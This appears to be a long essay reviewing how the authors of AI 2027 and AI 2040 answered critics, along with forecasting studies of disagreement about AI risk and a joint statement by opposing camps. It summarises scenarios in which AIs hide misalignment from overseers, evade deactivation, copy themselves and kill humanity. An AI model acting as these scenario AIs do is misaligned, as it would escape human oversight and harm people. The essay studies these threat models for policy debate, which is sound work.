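Harms agrees with much of *AI 2027*, including the danger of extinction. But in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which he wrote in his own name for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he calls it "very wrong" to treat one company as three or more months ahead of its rivals. He expects rivals to stay close because of what he calls slipstream effects, as researchers change jobs and talk at parties, companies publish results, and spies steal them. He points out that OpenAI once had a clear lead and lost it.

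The team replied that most industries have a technological leader, and that in an intelligence explosion even a small lead in time becomes a large gap in ability. The arithmetic supports the second point, since a two-month lead equals about four years of ordinary progress when AI speeds up research 25 times.

But Harms had noticed that the authors expect gaps to widen, and his slipstream effects are a reason the gaps might not. If a leaked idea reaches rivals in two weeks, the leader is ahead by about one year of ordinary progress instead of four. The team restated the assumption he was questioning, when they could have argued that secrecy would slow such leaks, or that the leader's AIs would produce too many ideas for anyone to carry to a rival.

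They also listed eight of Harms's disagreements, called many of them good points without saying which, and answered three. One of the three was that the Trump administration is too unpredictable to forecast. They replied that it had recently stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, so good advice could still influence it. The administration allowed the sales again in July 2025, which rather supports Harms's view that it is unpredictable.

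### Leicht on deployment and investment

Leicht argued that AI progress will slow as AI becomes more important, because start-ups will turn into corporate service providers, customers will use computing power that could have gone to research, and the public will turn against the technology.

Kokotajlo and colleagues agreed that these effects are real, but replied that in their scenario most of the progress happens before the public can use the newest AIs. Leicht had predicted this answer. He argued that investors and governments have to keep increasing their bets on AI, so companies will need to show market success to justify them. The team printed this counterargument and replied that the intelligence explosion would take only about a year, and that private demonstrations would keep investors happy for that long. They cited Safe Superintelligence, a company valued at $30 billion without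 having made a product.

This is a good rebuttal, because the team stated the objection in a form Leicht would recognise and then answered his best reply. However, it depends on their answer to Newman's objection. If scarce chips stretched the takeoff from one year to five, companies would have to rely on private demonstrations for five years, and the example of one start-up's valuation would be much less reassuring.

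Lifland had less success with Philip, the host of the YouTube channel AI Explained, who doubted that high benchmark scores would soon translate into real work. Lifland directed him to the supplement that estimates this gap. Philip had read it, and replied that it left out two of his four concerns and assumed away a third. One of the four was that specialist companies own knowledge an AI would need, and would ration it because they know its value.

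### Dai on the AI that waits

Dai thought Agent-4 should have expected to be discovered, since it knows the techniques for detecting misalignment and can read network traffic as part of its security work. Kokotajlo called this a good objection but did not change the story. He defended Agent-4's passivity and added that the objection counts only against the slowdown ending, because if Agent-4 is good enough at politics to get its way, the result is the race ending. Harms would agree, since he thinks the slowdown ending depends on "wildly optimistic miracles".

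That is useful for readers to know, and it makes the concession larger than it first appears. If Agent-4 would have interfered, the committee's vote matters much less, and people would have had to act before Agent-4 could notice. Kokotajlo could have put his reasons in a footnote to the scenario, where readers would have seen both the weakness and his defence of it.

### A short reply to 1a3orn

When the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, it said its first task would be to respond to comments and critiques. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an early critique by the blogger 1a3orn, makes three main objections. Kokotajlo answered them in a few paragraphs.

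1a3orn complained that the deal has no procedure for settling disputes. Kokotajlo replied that if 1a3orn had a better idea than leaving governments to bargain case by case, the authors would gladly adopt it. It's fair to ask a critic of a recommendation for an alternative. But 1a3orn had also suggested that the procedure is missing because any rule that suited the United States would tend not to suit China, and vice versa. If so, nobody can supply a procedure. Kokotajlo could have tested this by naming one, even a crude one, and arguing that both governments would sign it.

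1a3orn also doubted that China would want a deal. The United States leads by perhaps eight months in AI models, but China leads in batteries, power plants, industrial robots and much else, and its leaders may not feel that they are losing. Kokotajlo granted that if China caught up, or didn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal, this would significantly undermine the argument. He added that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, since whichever side is behind wants a deal more. 1a3orn accepted that. But this doesn't fully answer the objection, because both governments have to want a deal at the same time. Zvi reports that some critics expect a deadlock in which China refuses to stay behind and the United States insists on staying ahead.

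The third objection was about surveillance. Plan A lets governments monitor the computers that run AI, and it expects AI to run nearly everything. The plan protects some private use through "zero data retention", under which companies keep no record of what people ask. But 1a3orn found that it reserves only the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips for this, and allows up to 100 billion with no such protection, a million times as much. The plan also bans new advanced open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own machines.

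Kokotajlo asked whether surveillance would be any less bad under the alternatives. He also wrote that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban on open weights and with far more private use, and asked whether those changes would satisfy 1a3orn. Another reader objected that lifting the ban would let terrorists engineer pandemics. One of the authors agreed that it probably would eventually, but thought the defences built in the early 2030s might prevent the worst.

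Another commenter said the US government can already, in theory, watch conversations with AIs that run on large companies' servers, and asked what Plan A would take away. 1a3orn answered that it would mainly take away open-weight models, which small companies can run on machines they control. 1a3orn added that even people who never use these models benefit from having the option, much as they do with strong encryption. The commenter agreed that this was a real loss, but asked how likely open models were to survive without Plan A. 1a3orn thought the chance was pretty low, but saw no reason to stop fighting for them. The objection to universal surveillance had by then become mostly an objection to the ban on open weights, which Kokotajlo had already said the plan could manage without.

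### Krier's nine objections

Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, got a much longer and angrier reply. The original version of *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* opened by saying that his criticism contained mostly "flat assertions, not real argumentation". It then listed six quotations from his criticism under the heading "False Representations" before answering his nine objections in turn. Four of his arguments matter most.

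The first objection concerns planning. Krier argues that governments usually write strategies that keep their options open, and that a step-by-step plan for something as broad as AI and the economy ends up resembling central planning and leaves too little room for trial and error. The authors answered that Plan A has no central planner. According to the AI Futures Project, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders under the plan, and the authors propose tradable permits for several of its limits. They also said the plan gives the world ten more years of trial and error before superintelligence.

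Plan A and Krier mean different things by trial and error. Plan A gives people more time to experiment with AIs and with rules for them, but it first commits two governments to a monitoring system that would be very hard to undo. The plan can be a large bet, as Krier says, and still give people time to learn. Settling the disagreement would require comparing the chance that the monitoring system is a mistake with the chance that a fast takeoff leaves no time to correct any mistake.

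Krier's argument about state power is stronger. He thinks the worst horrors came more often from states than from companies. Plan A lets governments tap data centre networks and shut down most training, and its inspections are meant to catch countries that break the deal, not officials who abuse it. The authors replied that the American president can already take over a company under the Defense Production Act or block its products with export controls. They asked, "How exactly is Plan A giving them more power than they already have?" The taps would let the public and foreign governments see what the US government can already see.

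A commenter answered that exercising such powers uses up a lot of a president's political capital, and that courts may overrule him. One of the authors conceded in the comments that Plan A involves governments in AI more than they are now, and that anyone who expects this to go badly has found "a genuine downside". This is a better answer than the one in the post because it states what readers would be trading for safety.

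Alexander defended the plan separately in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He points out that American regulators control the factories that make the sedative Xanax without turning life into a panopticon, and that chip factories are fewer and belong to bigger companies. He expects such rules would make the chip industry one of the more annoying to work in and change little else, though he considers exceptions. The comparison suits the part of Plan A that regulates chip-making, but it is less reassuring about the taps, which affect everyone who uses an AI.

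On economics, Krier doubts that AI will spread through society as fast as the authors think, that its profits will all go to the AI companies, and that growth will reach 50% a year in 2032. His best objection is that the authors' model moves far too quickly from AIs that can perform tasks to robots that are reliable, legal to use and able to replace almost all labour. The authors corrected some of his descriptions, noting for example that Nvidia and others would profit too, and that publishing all research would cut the AI companies' profits. On his other points, they referred to arguments they had published elsewhere. Krier had said he lacked time to go into the details of their economics supplement, so it was reasonable to refer him to it, but they could have explained in a paragraph how robots would overcome the legal obstacles.

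Krier found the politics naive. He took the authors to be saying that China would like the plan because it fixes everything. He asked what would happen to Taiwan. He also asked whether they knew how the Chinese state works, since they expect the public in both countries to see what regulators are doing and why. Friedman raises a similar problem, that AI could concentrate power further in the Chinese party-state, and adds that Congress, the courts and the states can all obstruct an American president. The authors replied that the status quo is terrible for China and that its leaders will realise this as the United States stays ahead. They conceded that their tax on AI persuasion, which Krier had called absurd, needed a better design. They did not address Taiwan or openness in China.

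### Disagreement or misrepresentation

Readers objected to the heading almost at once. One commenter thought some of the quotations did misrepresent the plan, while others were judgments about what it would lead to, and asked the authors to say which were which. Another found the reply "too angry", said it made Krier look better, and complained that the authors denied saying things when they had said something quite similar. A third thought both sides had been unreasonable in places.

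The commenters were largely right. Here are the six items, with a judgment on each.

| What Krier wrote | The authors' answer | Kind of dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The plan leaves little space for trial and error | It adds ten years for it | Disagreement |
| The authors think AI companies take all the profits, Plan A barely reduces them, and de facto nationalisation is best | Other companies profit, Plan A cuts the profits, and the companies stay private | Partly misrepresentation |
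| The authors call the lack of a world planner a fundamental problem | They mention it as a constraint on the plan | Misrepresentation |
| The authors allow only three outcomes of AGI, all bad | The list was not exhaustive | Misrepresentation |
| An elite decides which research is permissible | Regulators ban only egregiously dangerous research, and the evidence is public | Disagreement |
| The plan is broadly like one from 2018 to solve alignment and hand it to the UN | Private companies work on alignment in their own ways | Disagreement |

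The distinction is hard to apply to Krier's phrase "de facto nationalisation". The companies stay privately owned under Plan A, so a reader who took Krier to mean state ownership would be wrong. But "de facto" usually means the state controls a company without owning it, and whether the plan amounts to that depends on how its regulators behave.

Two days after publication, the authors added a note to *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* saying the tone had been "unhelpfully combative". They removed the last two items in the table, which they considered the most ambiguous, and published a comparison of the old and new versions. One of them apologised in the comments. The authors still thought the removed items were misleading, and they kept the heading and a remark that Krier would know they didn't propose nationalisation "if he had read our plan".

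The corrections deserve credit, especially the public record of what changed. But the authors made another mistake in the comments, this one of substance. One of them said the central disagreement was whether AGI and superintelligence are real, and that Krier didn't believe in them in the author's sense. Krier had already written in his critique that his view "is not about capabilities", but about whether superintelligence must arrive as a single entity with its own drives. He had said much the same the previous September in a post quoted by New Savanna (2025), where he called it a category error to treat future AIs as something like a new species and noted that he used to be more sympathetic to the idea.

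The author's suspicion may still be correct. Krier doubts the robots and the 50% growth, and the author finds that people who cite real-world obstacles often turn out to expect weaker AIs. The author also held the suspicion tentatively, admitting to not understanding Krier's views well. But a rebuttal should start from what the critic says he believes and then argue that those beliefs commit him to something else.

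Krier seems not to have replied. Zvi writes that Krier had "precommitted to not engaging further", so it is unclear whether he accepts that he misread the remark about a central planner or thinks the authors missed his point. His silence also makes his critique less useful than Newman's, because he raised nine large objections, some in mocking terms, and nobody could ask him which of them, if answered, would change his mind.

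### Why some replies were more informative

The AI Futures Project answered the same objection twice, which allows a rough comparison. Both 1a3orn and Krier doubted that China would want the deal. Kokotajlo told 1a3orn that the argument would be much weaker if China caught up or didn't see the danger of falling behind. The reply to Krier was longer and more careful-looking, but it omitted this condition and said only that the project expected China's leaders to recognize this danger. Authors who have accused a critic of misrepresenting them have a reason to leave out a concession, because it would look like a retreat.

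Newman's exchange went well partly because he had made a real mistake. Greenblatt corrected it by explaining a definition, then told him that a better objection could be found in the supply of computing power. Newman blamed the text as well as himself for his misreading. He suggested that the authors list what a superhuman AI researcher has to be able to do, since the term sounds much narrower than its definition. When a careful reader gets a definition wrong, other readers probably have too, so authors can learn from the misreading even when the objection based on it fails.

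A friendly reply can still leave criticism unanswered. Kokotajlo was generous to 1a3orn but didn't answer the suspicion that no dispute procedure could suit both countries, and the team praised Harms but didn't address most of his points.

The authors could have avoided much of the trouble with Krier by sending him their summary of his objections before publishing, as titotal did with the timeline critique, which Lifland checked for errors. Krier might have refused to look at the summary, but if he had agreed, he could have corrected the remark about the world planner, and the authors would have learned that he didn't regard his doubts as doubts about superintelligence.

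## Opponents working together to locate their disagreement

Opponents can avoid disputes like the one between the AI Futures Project and Séb Krier by working together from the start. In an adversarial collaboration, they agree in advance on which questions to ask, what evidence would change each side's mind, or the wording of a text they will all sign. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman introduced the term, according to *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

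In an adversarial collaboration, opponents have to accept how their objections are described, and a neutral moderator often helps. Someone writing a rebuttal, by contrast, decides which objections to answer and how to describe them. The usual aim of the collaboration is to find a crux, a point that would change a person's overall conclusion if they changed their mind about it. Two people may argue for hours about economic growth and then discover that losing the argument wouldn't change either one's view of AI's dangers.

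Adversarial collaborators seldom win each other over. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had tried the method. About 34% reported a change of belief on one side or the other, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Two groups of forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has twice brought together people who disagree about AI risk. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and rewarded participants for sharing persuasive arguments. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction due to AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster (a generalist with an excellent forecasting record) put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Open Philanthropy gave FRI a $75,000 prize, and Schukraft called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview".

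Some readers blamed the format. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about extinction and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also considering a dozen other questions. FRI ran a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023, partly to test such criticisms. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study.

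The study had 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on a forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with an opponent, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for the cruxes of their disagreement.

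The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even this small change was partly a response to news. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited policy responses to AI.

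Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining gap. When each side listed the other's best arguments, the lists largely matched what the other side had written for itself. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

### How to measure a crux

The researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising, nearly all of them events that might happen by 2030. For each event C, participants gave its probability and the probability of catastrophe, U, if it happened. The researchers worked out the remaining number from

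P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U if not C).

A forecaster might put the probability of catastrophe at 25%, give a crux a 20% chance of happening, and expect to lower the 25% to 6.2% if it does. To be consistent, they must raise it to 29.7% if the crux doesn't happen. By FRI's measure, this crux is roughly 5% as informative as learning for certain whether the catastrophe happens. For at least half of the concerned group, the best available crux was about this informative or more so.

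Resolving a crux between two people should also bring their views closer together. The best crux was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AIs could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". The table shows two participants' estimates of the risk of catastrophe, under the aliases FRI gave them.

| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap |
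|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.2% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

In the median pair, Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22.2%. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the logarithmic scale that FRI uses, the answer would remove about 5% of the disagreement.

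Yael's own figures average 22.9%, so Yael can't expect to become less worried. The expected gap shrinks because Blake thinks the finding is less likely, which pulls its combined probability below Yael's. An ideal crux is therefore an event whose meaning both sides agree on but whose probability they dispute. This finding is far from ideal because it would raise Yael's estimate by more than seven points and Blake's by almost nothing.

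### What would have changed their minds

The next table gives group medians for five of the events. Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row may not be consistent with each other.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's risk if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AIs can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
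| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| American growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The first question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of opponents. Most of the expected convergence would come from evaluators finding nothing, because years without dangerous abilities would slightly reassure the concerned group. A positive finding would make the median sceptic ten times more worried, but that sceptic gave it only a 1% chance. Some concerned participants would see a positive finding as a sign that dangerous AI was close, while others would be glad that evaluators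 had caught the problem.

On average, the answer to the second question would move the groups further apart, because the median sceptic didn't care what alignment researchers thought. (Richard Ngo, later the paid critic of *AI 2040*, was one of the five.) Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Scenario authors who want to persuade sceptics therefore gain little by listing more reviewers from AI safety.

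Faster American growth would not have changed the median participant's estimate of the risk in either group. Participants also disagreed about whether much faster global growth would make catastrophe more likely. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, ten of them would raise their estimates, eight would lower them, and four would not change them. Plan A's critics have put a lot of effort into disputing its forecast of 50% growth, but winning that argument might not change anyone's view of the danger.

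### A gap of 405 years

The groups agreed more about what AI would eventually be able to do. The concerned group gave a median probability of 88% that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the sceptics gave 90%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics thought some important tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind, and society might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems widely.

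The concerned group gave a 40% chance to a set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction and the loss of half the population, and the sceptics gave 30%. So the groups disagree more about when AI will do great harm than about whether it will.

Rosenberg and colleagues also found disagreements that go beyond AI. Sceptics wanted real demonstrations of danger and distrusted long theoretical arguments, while the concerned group gave such arguments more weight. Many sceptics listed the steps that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied their probabilities. Some concerned participants did the same with the steps that would have to go right for humanity to survive. Either method can produce a low probability, so a person's estimate of the risk depends heavily on which outcome they treat as the default.

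These results come from 22 people, who spent ten minutes or less on most of the conditional forecasts. One question asked how likely a catastrophe would be if AIs killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. The concerned group's median estimate was 37% after ten minutes. When they spent about an hour on a version of the question, it was 17%, which was lower than their estimate without the killings. Small differences between cruxes therefore mean very little.

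### The forecasts so far

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts in 2030. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up that September found that both groups had badly underestimated near-term progress. Superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that occurred.

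This is a reason to trust the superforecasters' dates for AI less. It is a much weaker reason to distrust their estimates of extinction risk, because the two groups often agreed about short-term developments and still disagreed about the danger.

The event described in the 2023 question about novel mathematics has very probably happened as well. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991. Sceptics had thought such an event twice as likely as the concerned group did, and neither group expected to change its view of the risk much if it happened. The question about AIs that copy themselves stays open until the end of 2030.

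### A statement that both sides signed

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint text by opponents in the debate over scenarios. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen signed it for *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan signed it for *AI as Normal Technology*. Kapoor and Narayanan, whose paper came out in the same month as *AI 2027*, expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, brought the group together and wrote the first draft.

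At a workshop in July 2025, Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. FRI had run into much the same difficulty, which is some evidence that the problem lies in the subject rather than in one badly chosen set of questions.

The AI Futures Project had already published its own rebuttal, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which argued against six of the essay's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning it. The joint text shows that much of this disagreement concerns "strong AGI", meaning AI that does virtually everything at least as well as top humans, but faster and cheaper. Both sides expect AI to spread gradually and work mostly as a tool until strong AGI exists. They agreed on eleven points in all, and for several they also recorded where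 they still differ.

| Both sides signed | The *AI 2027* side adds | Kapoor and Narayanan add |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI in the near future would not be a normal technology | It will more likely than not arrive within a decade | Building it requires feedback from the real world, which limits the pace |
| AI will probably soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | Some benchmarks are important evidence about automating AI research | People will still outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
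| Alignment is unsolved, so AI needs other controls too | Those controls will fail as AIs become increasingly superhuman | Those controls will help manage AI's effects |
| Rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous | AI research by AIs could cause an intelligence explosion | A lack of real-world data and other bottlenecks could prevent one |

They also agreed that AIs should not control critical systems, that independent auditors should evaluate frontier models, and that governments need more technical expertise. But they gave no shared probability of strong AGI or catastrophe, and they took no position on a treaty or on limits to computing power, which are the questions Plan A depends on.

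### Agreement in words only

The main objection to joint statements is that people can agree on a sentence while disagreeing about how capable AI will become. In this one, the signers call it "possible" that AI will saturate a long list of benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Someone who thinks that 10% likely and someone who thinks it 95% likely could both sign. Kapoor and Narayanan could also easily agree that strong AGI would not be normal, because they don't expect it soon.

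FRI's forecasters agreed about AI that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive work but gave dates four centuries apart for what follows, which shows how large a hidden disagreement can be. Timothy B. Lee, whom Zvi quotes, describes an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people who don't. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which compares the normal-technology view with *AI 2027*, includes the heading "It is hard to understand one worldview when you're committed to another".

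The objection holds against anyone who cites the statement as proof that the two camps now expect the same future. It is weaker against the method, because the signers printed their reservations beside the points they agreed on. Probabilities would have shown the disagreement more clearly. The *AI 2027* side gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030 (Kokotajlo), 2033 (Larsen) and 2035 (Lifland), but Kapoor and Narayanan gave none. If all five had stated the chance of strong AGI by 2035, readers could have seen how far apart they were.

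Opponents can also agree on a prediction that turns out to be wrong. The signers expected that in early 2029 AIs would still be unable to discover new science independently. OpenAI's proof makes that doubtful, at least for anyone who counts mathematics as science. Their forecast about benchmarks looks better. In November 2026 ARC Prize verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, one of the tests the signers had named, but only in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Both camps had signed both predictions, so neither result favours one camp over the other.

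### Looking for a better test

The signers said they were still working together on measurements that would show which future was coming. A year later, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called STABL. Its first research question is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. They plan to test repeatedly whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In the first results, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the agents' papers.

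The Asterisk statement marks a change of emphasis for Kapoor and Narayanan. A footnote quotes an earlier post in which they explained that they rarely discussed self-improvement because they didn't think it would lead to superintelligence. They added that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved self-improvement. It is therefore close to an ideal crux, because both sides agree which view it would support but disagree about whether it will happen.

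Kapoor and colleagues have changed their research more than their forecast. They still expect the pace to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities. They say they take self-improvement seriously because their model of progress differs from the one behind most forecasts of self-improvement. The new tests therefore continue the work begun in the joint statement, but they aren't evidence that the statement changed anyone's mind.

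Any effect on the other side is even harder to see. Plan A favours open research and wide use of AI, in line with the points about transparency and diffusion. But the team might have included open research anyway, because the plan also needs it so that the United States and China can check on each other.

### Triggers agreed in advance

In July 2026, Vitalik Buterin proposed a different kind of agreement, under which a slowdown would begin only if enough triggers, such as unemployment above 25%, occurred within a set time. He proposed it because he thinks that supporters and critics of *AI 2040* disagree mainly about how fast AI will progress, and he doesn't know who is right. Supporters would accept the agreement because they expect enough triggers to occur in time, and critics would accept it because they don't.

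Zvi doubts that anyone would honour such a deal, and also asks who would make it. Buterin suggests that social media platforms could help the public find and make these bargains without relying on governments and chief executives, though he admits this is probably naive. His suggestion doesn't answer Zvi's objection, because a platform's users can't stop a training run. A legislature could write the triggers into law, which would at least settle who has to act, but a later legislature could repeal that law.

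The proposal doesn't work yet as a binding contract, but it could still get critics to say more exactly what would change their minds. The writer Ramez Naam, who calls Plan A a recipe for authoritarianism, said he would reconsider if he saw evidence of a fast takeoff, a risk of losing control and "plausible anti social volition". Zvi suspects that no evidence would satisfy Naam. If Naam named a measurement and a date, readers could check which of them was right.

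The choice of trigger matters too. Unemployment would be a poor warning of the events in *AI 2027*, because most of the progress happens before the public can use the newest AIs. A measured jump in the speed of AI research would come earlier, but outsiders would need access to the companies to see it. Both sides of the joint statement already support more transparency and independent audits.

A trigger also doesn't have to bring the two sides' probabilities together. In FRI's study, even two separate events in which AIs killed large and growing numbers of people would have raised the median sceptic's estimate of existential catastrophe to only 1.3%. But one sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. Such a sceptic could support a slowdown after a trigger and still think the other side's forecasts were far too high.

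## Which objections the authors accepted and which they rejected

A record of what changed authors' minds is better evidence than their statements in advance about what would. The AI Futures Project has kept an unusually full record. Since April 2025, it has answered critics at length and graded its own predictions, and in 2026 it published three updates to its forecasts.

### Two titles with a year in them

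Kokotajlo and colleagues added their note about the modal year to the front page of *AI 2027* on 22 November 2025, writing that it was there "to prevent misunderstandings". They did not change the title or the story.

Two months later, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast of when AI might destroy humanity. The Irish Examiner ran *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, and AI Futures Project disputed a Guardian article with a nearly identical headline. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the journalists' mistakes. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030, but some journalists compared the old modal year with the new median, which made the change look a year larger. Journalists had also attributed the default dates on the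 new model's website to Kokotajlo, when they were Lifland's. The group accepted some of the blame because it had not shown its old medians or its new mode prominently, and it changed the website to open with Kokotajlo's figures.

By then the authors no longer disagreed with critics who thought 2027 was too early. When Lunt predicted slower progress, one author replied that "we actually all agree" that timelines extend past 2027, and asked for Lunt's median.

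The authors still put a year in the title of their next scenario, although Ngo had advised them to remove the later dates. Zvi defends them and calls such advice "Isolated Demands For Anti-Virality". He thinks people who stop at a headline would never have read the details, and that a striking date may draw some of them in. That is probably true of casual readers, but the journalists had read enough to write articles and still confused the mode with the median. The year 2040 is also easier to misread than 2027, because it is when superintelligence arrives in the scenario if governments follow the plan. Without a deal, it arrives in 2030. Anyone who reads the title as a forecast will think the group has moved its predicted date more than a decade later.

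### From no plan to Plan A

Zvi writes that one strong criticism of *AI 2027* was that it didn't tell anyone what to do. He compares the change of course in its happier ending to a hail mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football. Kokotajlo and colleagues had warned readers that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation", but they published a recommendation fifteen months later.

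The complaint came before *AI 2040* but may not have caused it. Plan A closely resembles the ending with a longer slowdown that the team tried and failed to write for *AI 2027*. The authors could write such an ending once they were recommending America's choices instead of predicting them.

*AI 2040* briefly describes four alternatives to the plan it recommends. In Plan B, the United States sabotages Chinese projects to gain time. In Plan C, the leading company uses its lead to work on safety, much as in the slowdown ending. Plan D is a race to superintelligence, and Plan S is a complete shutdown.

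Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written and prefers Plan S. He still calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, and thinks attempting it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut down AI development. The authors are sympathetic to a shutdown but expect it to be unstable and hard to win support for. Under Plan A, by contrast, AI keeps improving and people receive a share of the wealth.

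That is a reason to expect Plan A to last longer, but the world would also be more dangerous when it ended. By the mid-2030s, Plan A has produced AIs as good as top human experts. A shutdown that collapsed then would leave much weaker AIs, if it had really stopped the research. Plan A is therefore better only if people use the extra years, and the AIs, to make real progress on alignment. Soares expects them to converge on wrong answers instead, so the choice between the two plans depends mostly on whether he is right.

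### Davidson's dry tinder

Tom Davidson, whose earlier takeoff model the group has discussed, worries that Plan A would pile up "dry tinder". If governments hold AI back while factories keep making chips, a country that breaks the deal could use the whole stockpile at once. AI could then improve far more suddenly than if nobody had slowed it down.

The numbers in *AI 2040* make this a serious worry. The plan allows computing power equal to as many as 100 billion H100 chips, 500 times the world's total of about 200 million at the start of 2029. If the two sides reached that limit and then destroyed 99% of their chips in a dispute, the equivalent of a billion H100s would remain, five times as many as when the deal began.

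Zvi points out that the authors had already answered Davidson's objection, partly in a supplement and partly with mutually assured compute destruction. But mutually assured compute destruction works only if almost all the compute is destroyed, and a government that expected its rival to keep 1% of its compute would have a strong reason to do the same.

### The logistics of extinction

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, an AI called Consensus-1 kills almost everyone in 2030 because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026), Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, accepts that superintelligence is possible and that it could have bad goals. But Kaveh objects that extinction scenarios like this one spend tens of thousands of words on how such an AI arises and then "wrap up the omnicide part in two or three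 vague paragraphs".

Kaveh thinks the authors treat the physical world like a computer to hack or a chessboard. In chess, you can be sure that a much stronger player will beat you even if you can't predict their moves. Kaveh argues that this doesn't carry over to physical projects, because any AI, however clever, would need a long time to move enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation, and somebody would probably notice the preparations for an attack on every country at once.

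The authors answer the objection about secrecy better than the one about speed. As Lifland explained to AXRP, the AIs in the race ending build up their industry openly from 2028, because any country that refused would fall behind. The AIs therefore need to hide only the weapon. By 2030 people may still formally approve decisions, but they have little power.

Speed is harder to defend. Suppose, for illustration, that AI-run industry makes up 1% of the world's industrial capacity at the start of 2028 and has to match all of today's capacity by 2030. It would have to double almost seven times, about once every three and a half months. If it doubled once a year, it would get there in the second half of 2034. But slower growth would delay the ending more than change it, since Lifland says the AIs "are not in a rush" and the team thinks people lost control in 2027 in the scenario. Kaveh's argument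 is therefore much stronger against extinction by 2030 than against extinction at any time.

The LessWrong post, from 14 November 2026, had three points and one comment. The authors have not answered it and may not know it exists.

### Seventeen objections

The first nine rows of the table concern *AI 2027* and the other eight concern *AI 2040*.

| Objection | Critic | Outcome | What changed | Later evidence |
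|---|---|---|---|---|
| The title promises AGI in 2027 | Many readers | Accepted | A note on the front page | Newspapers still confused mode and median |
| There is no plan | Readers | Accepted | The authors wrote *AI 2040* | Their newest forecast leaves less time for it |
| The timeline code has faults | titotal, Johnson | Accepted | Repairs, then a new model | Dates moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026 |
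| Time horizons may not double faster and faster | titotal | Rebutted | Now only one of three methods uses time horizons | Still open |
| Slow tasks will hold up the takeoff | Newman | Rebutted | Nothing | AI speeds up progress about 1.7 times, too little to test claims of 250 |
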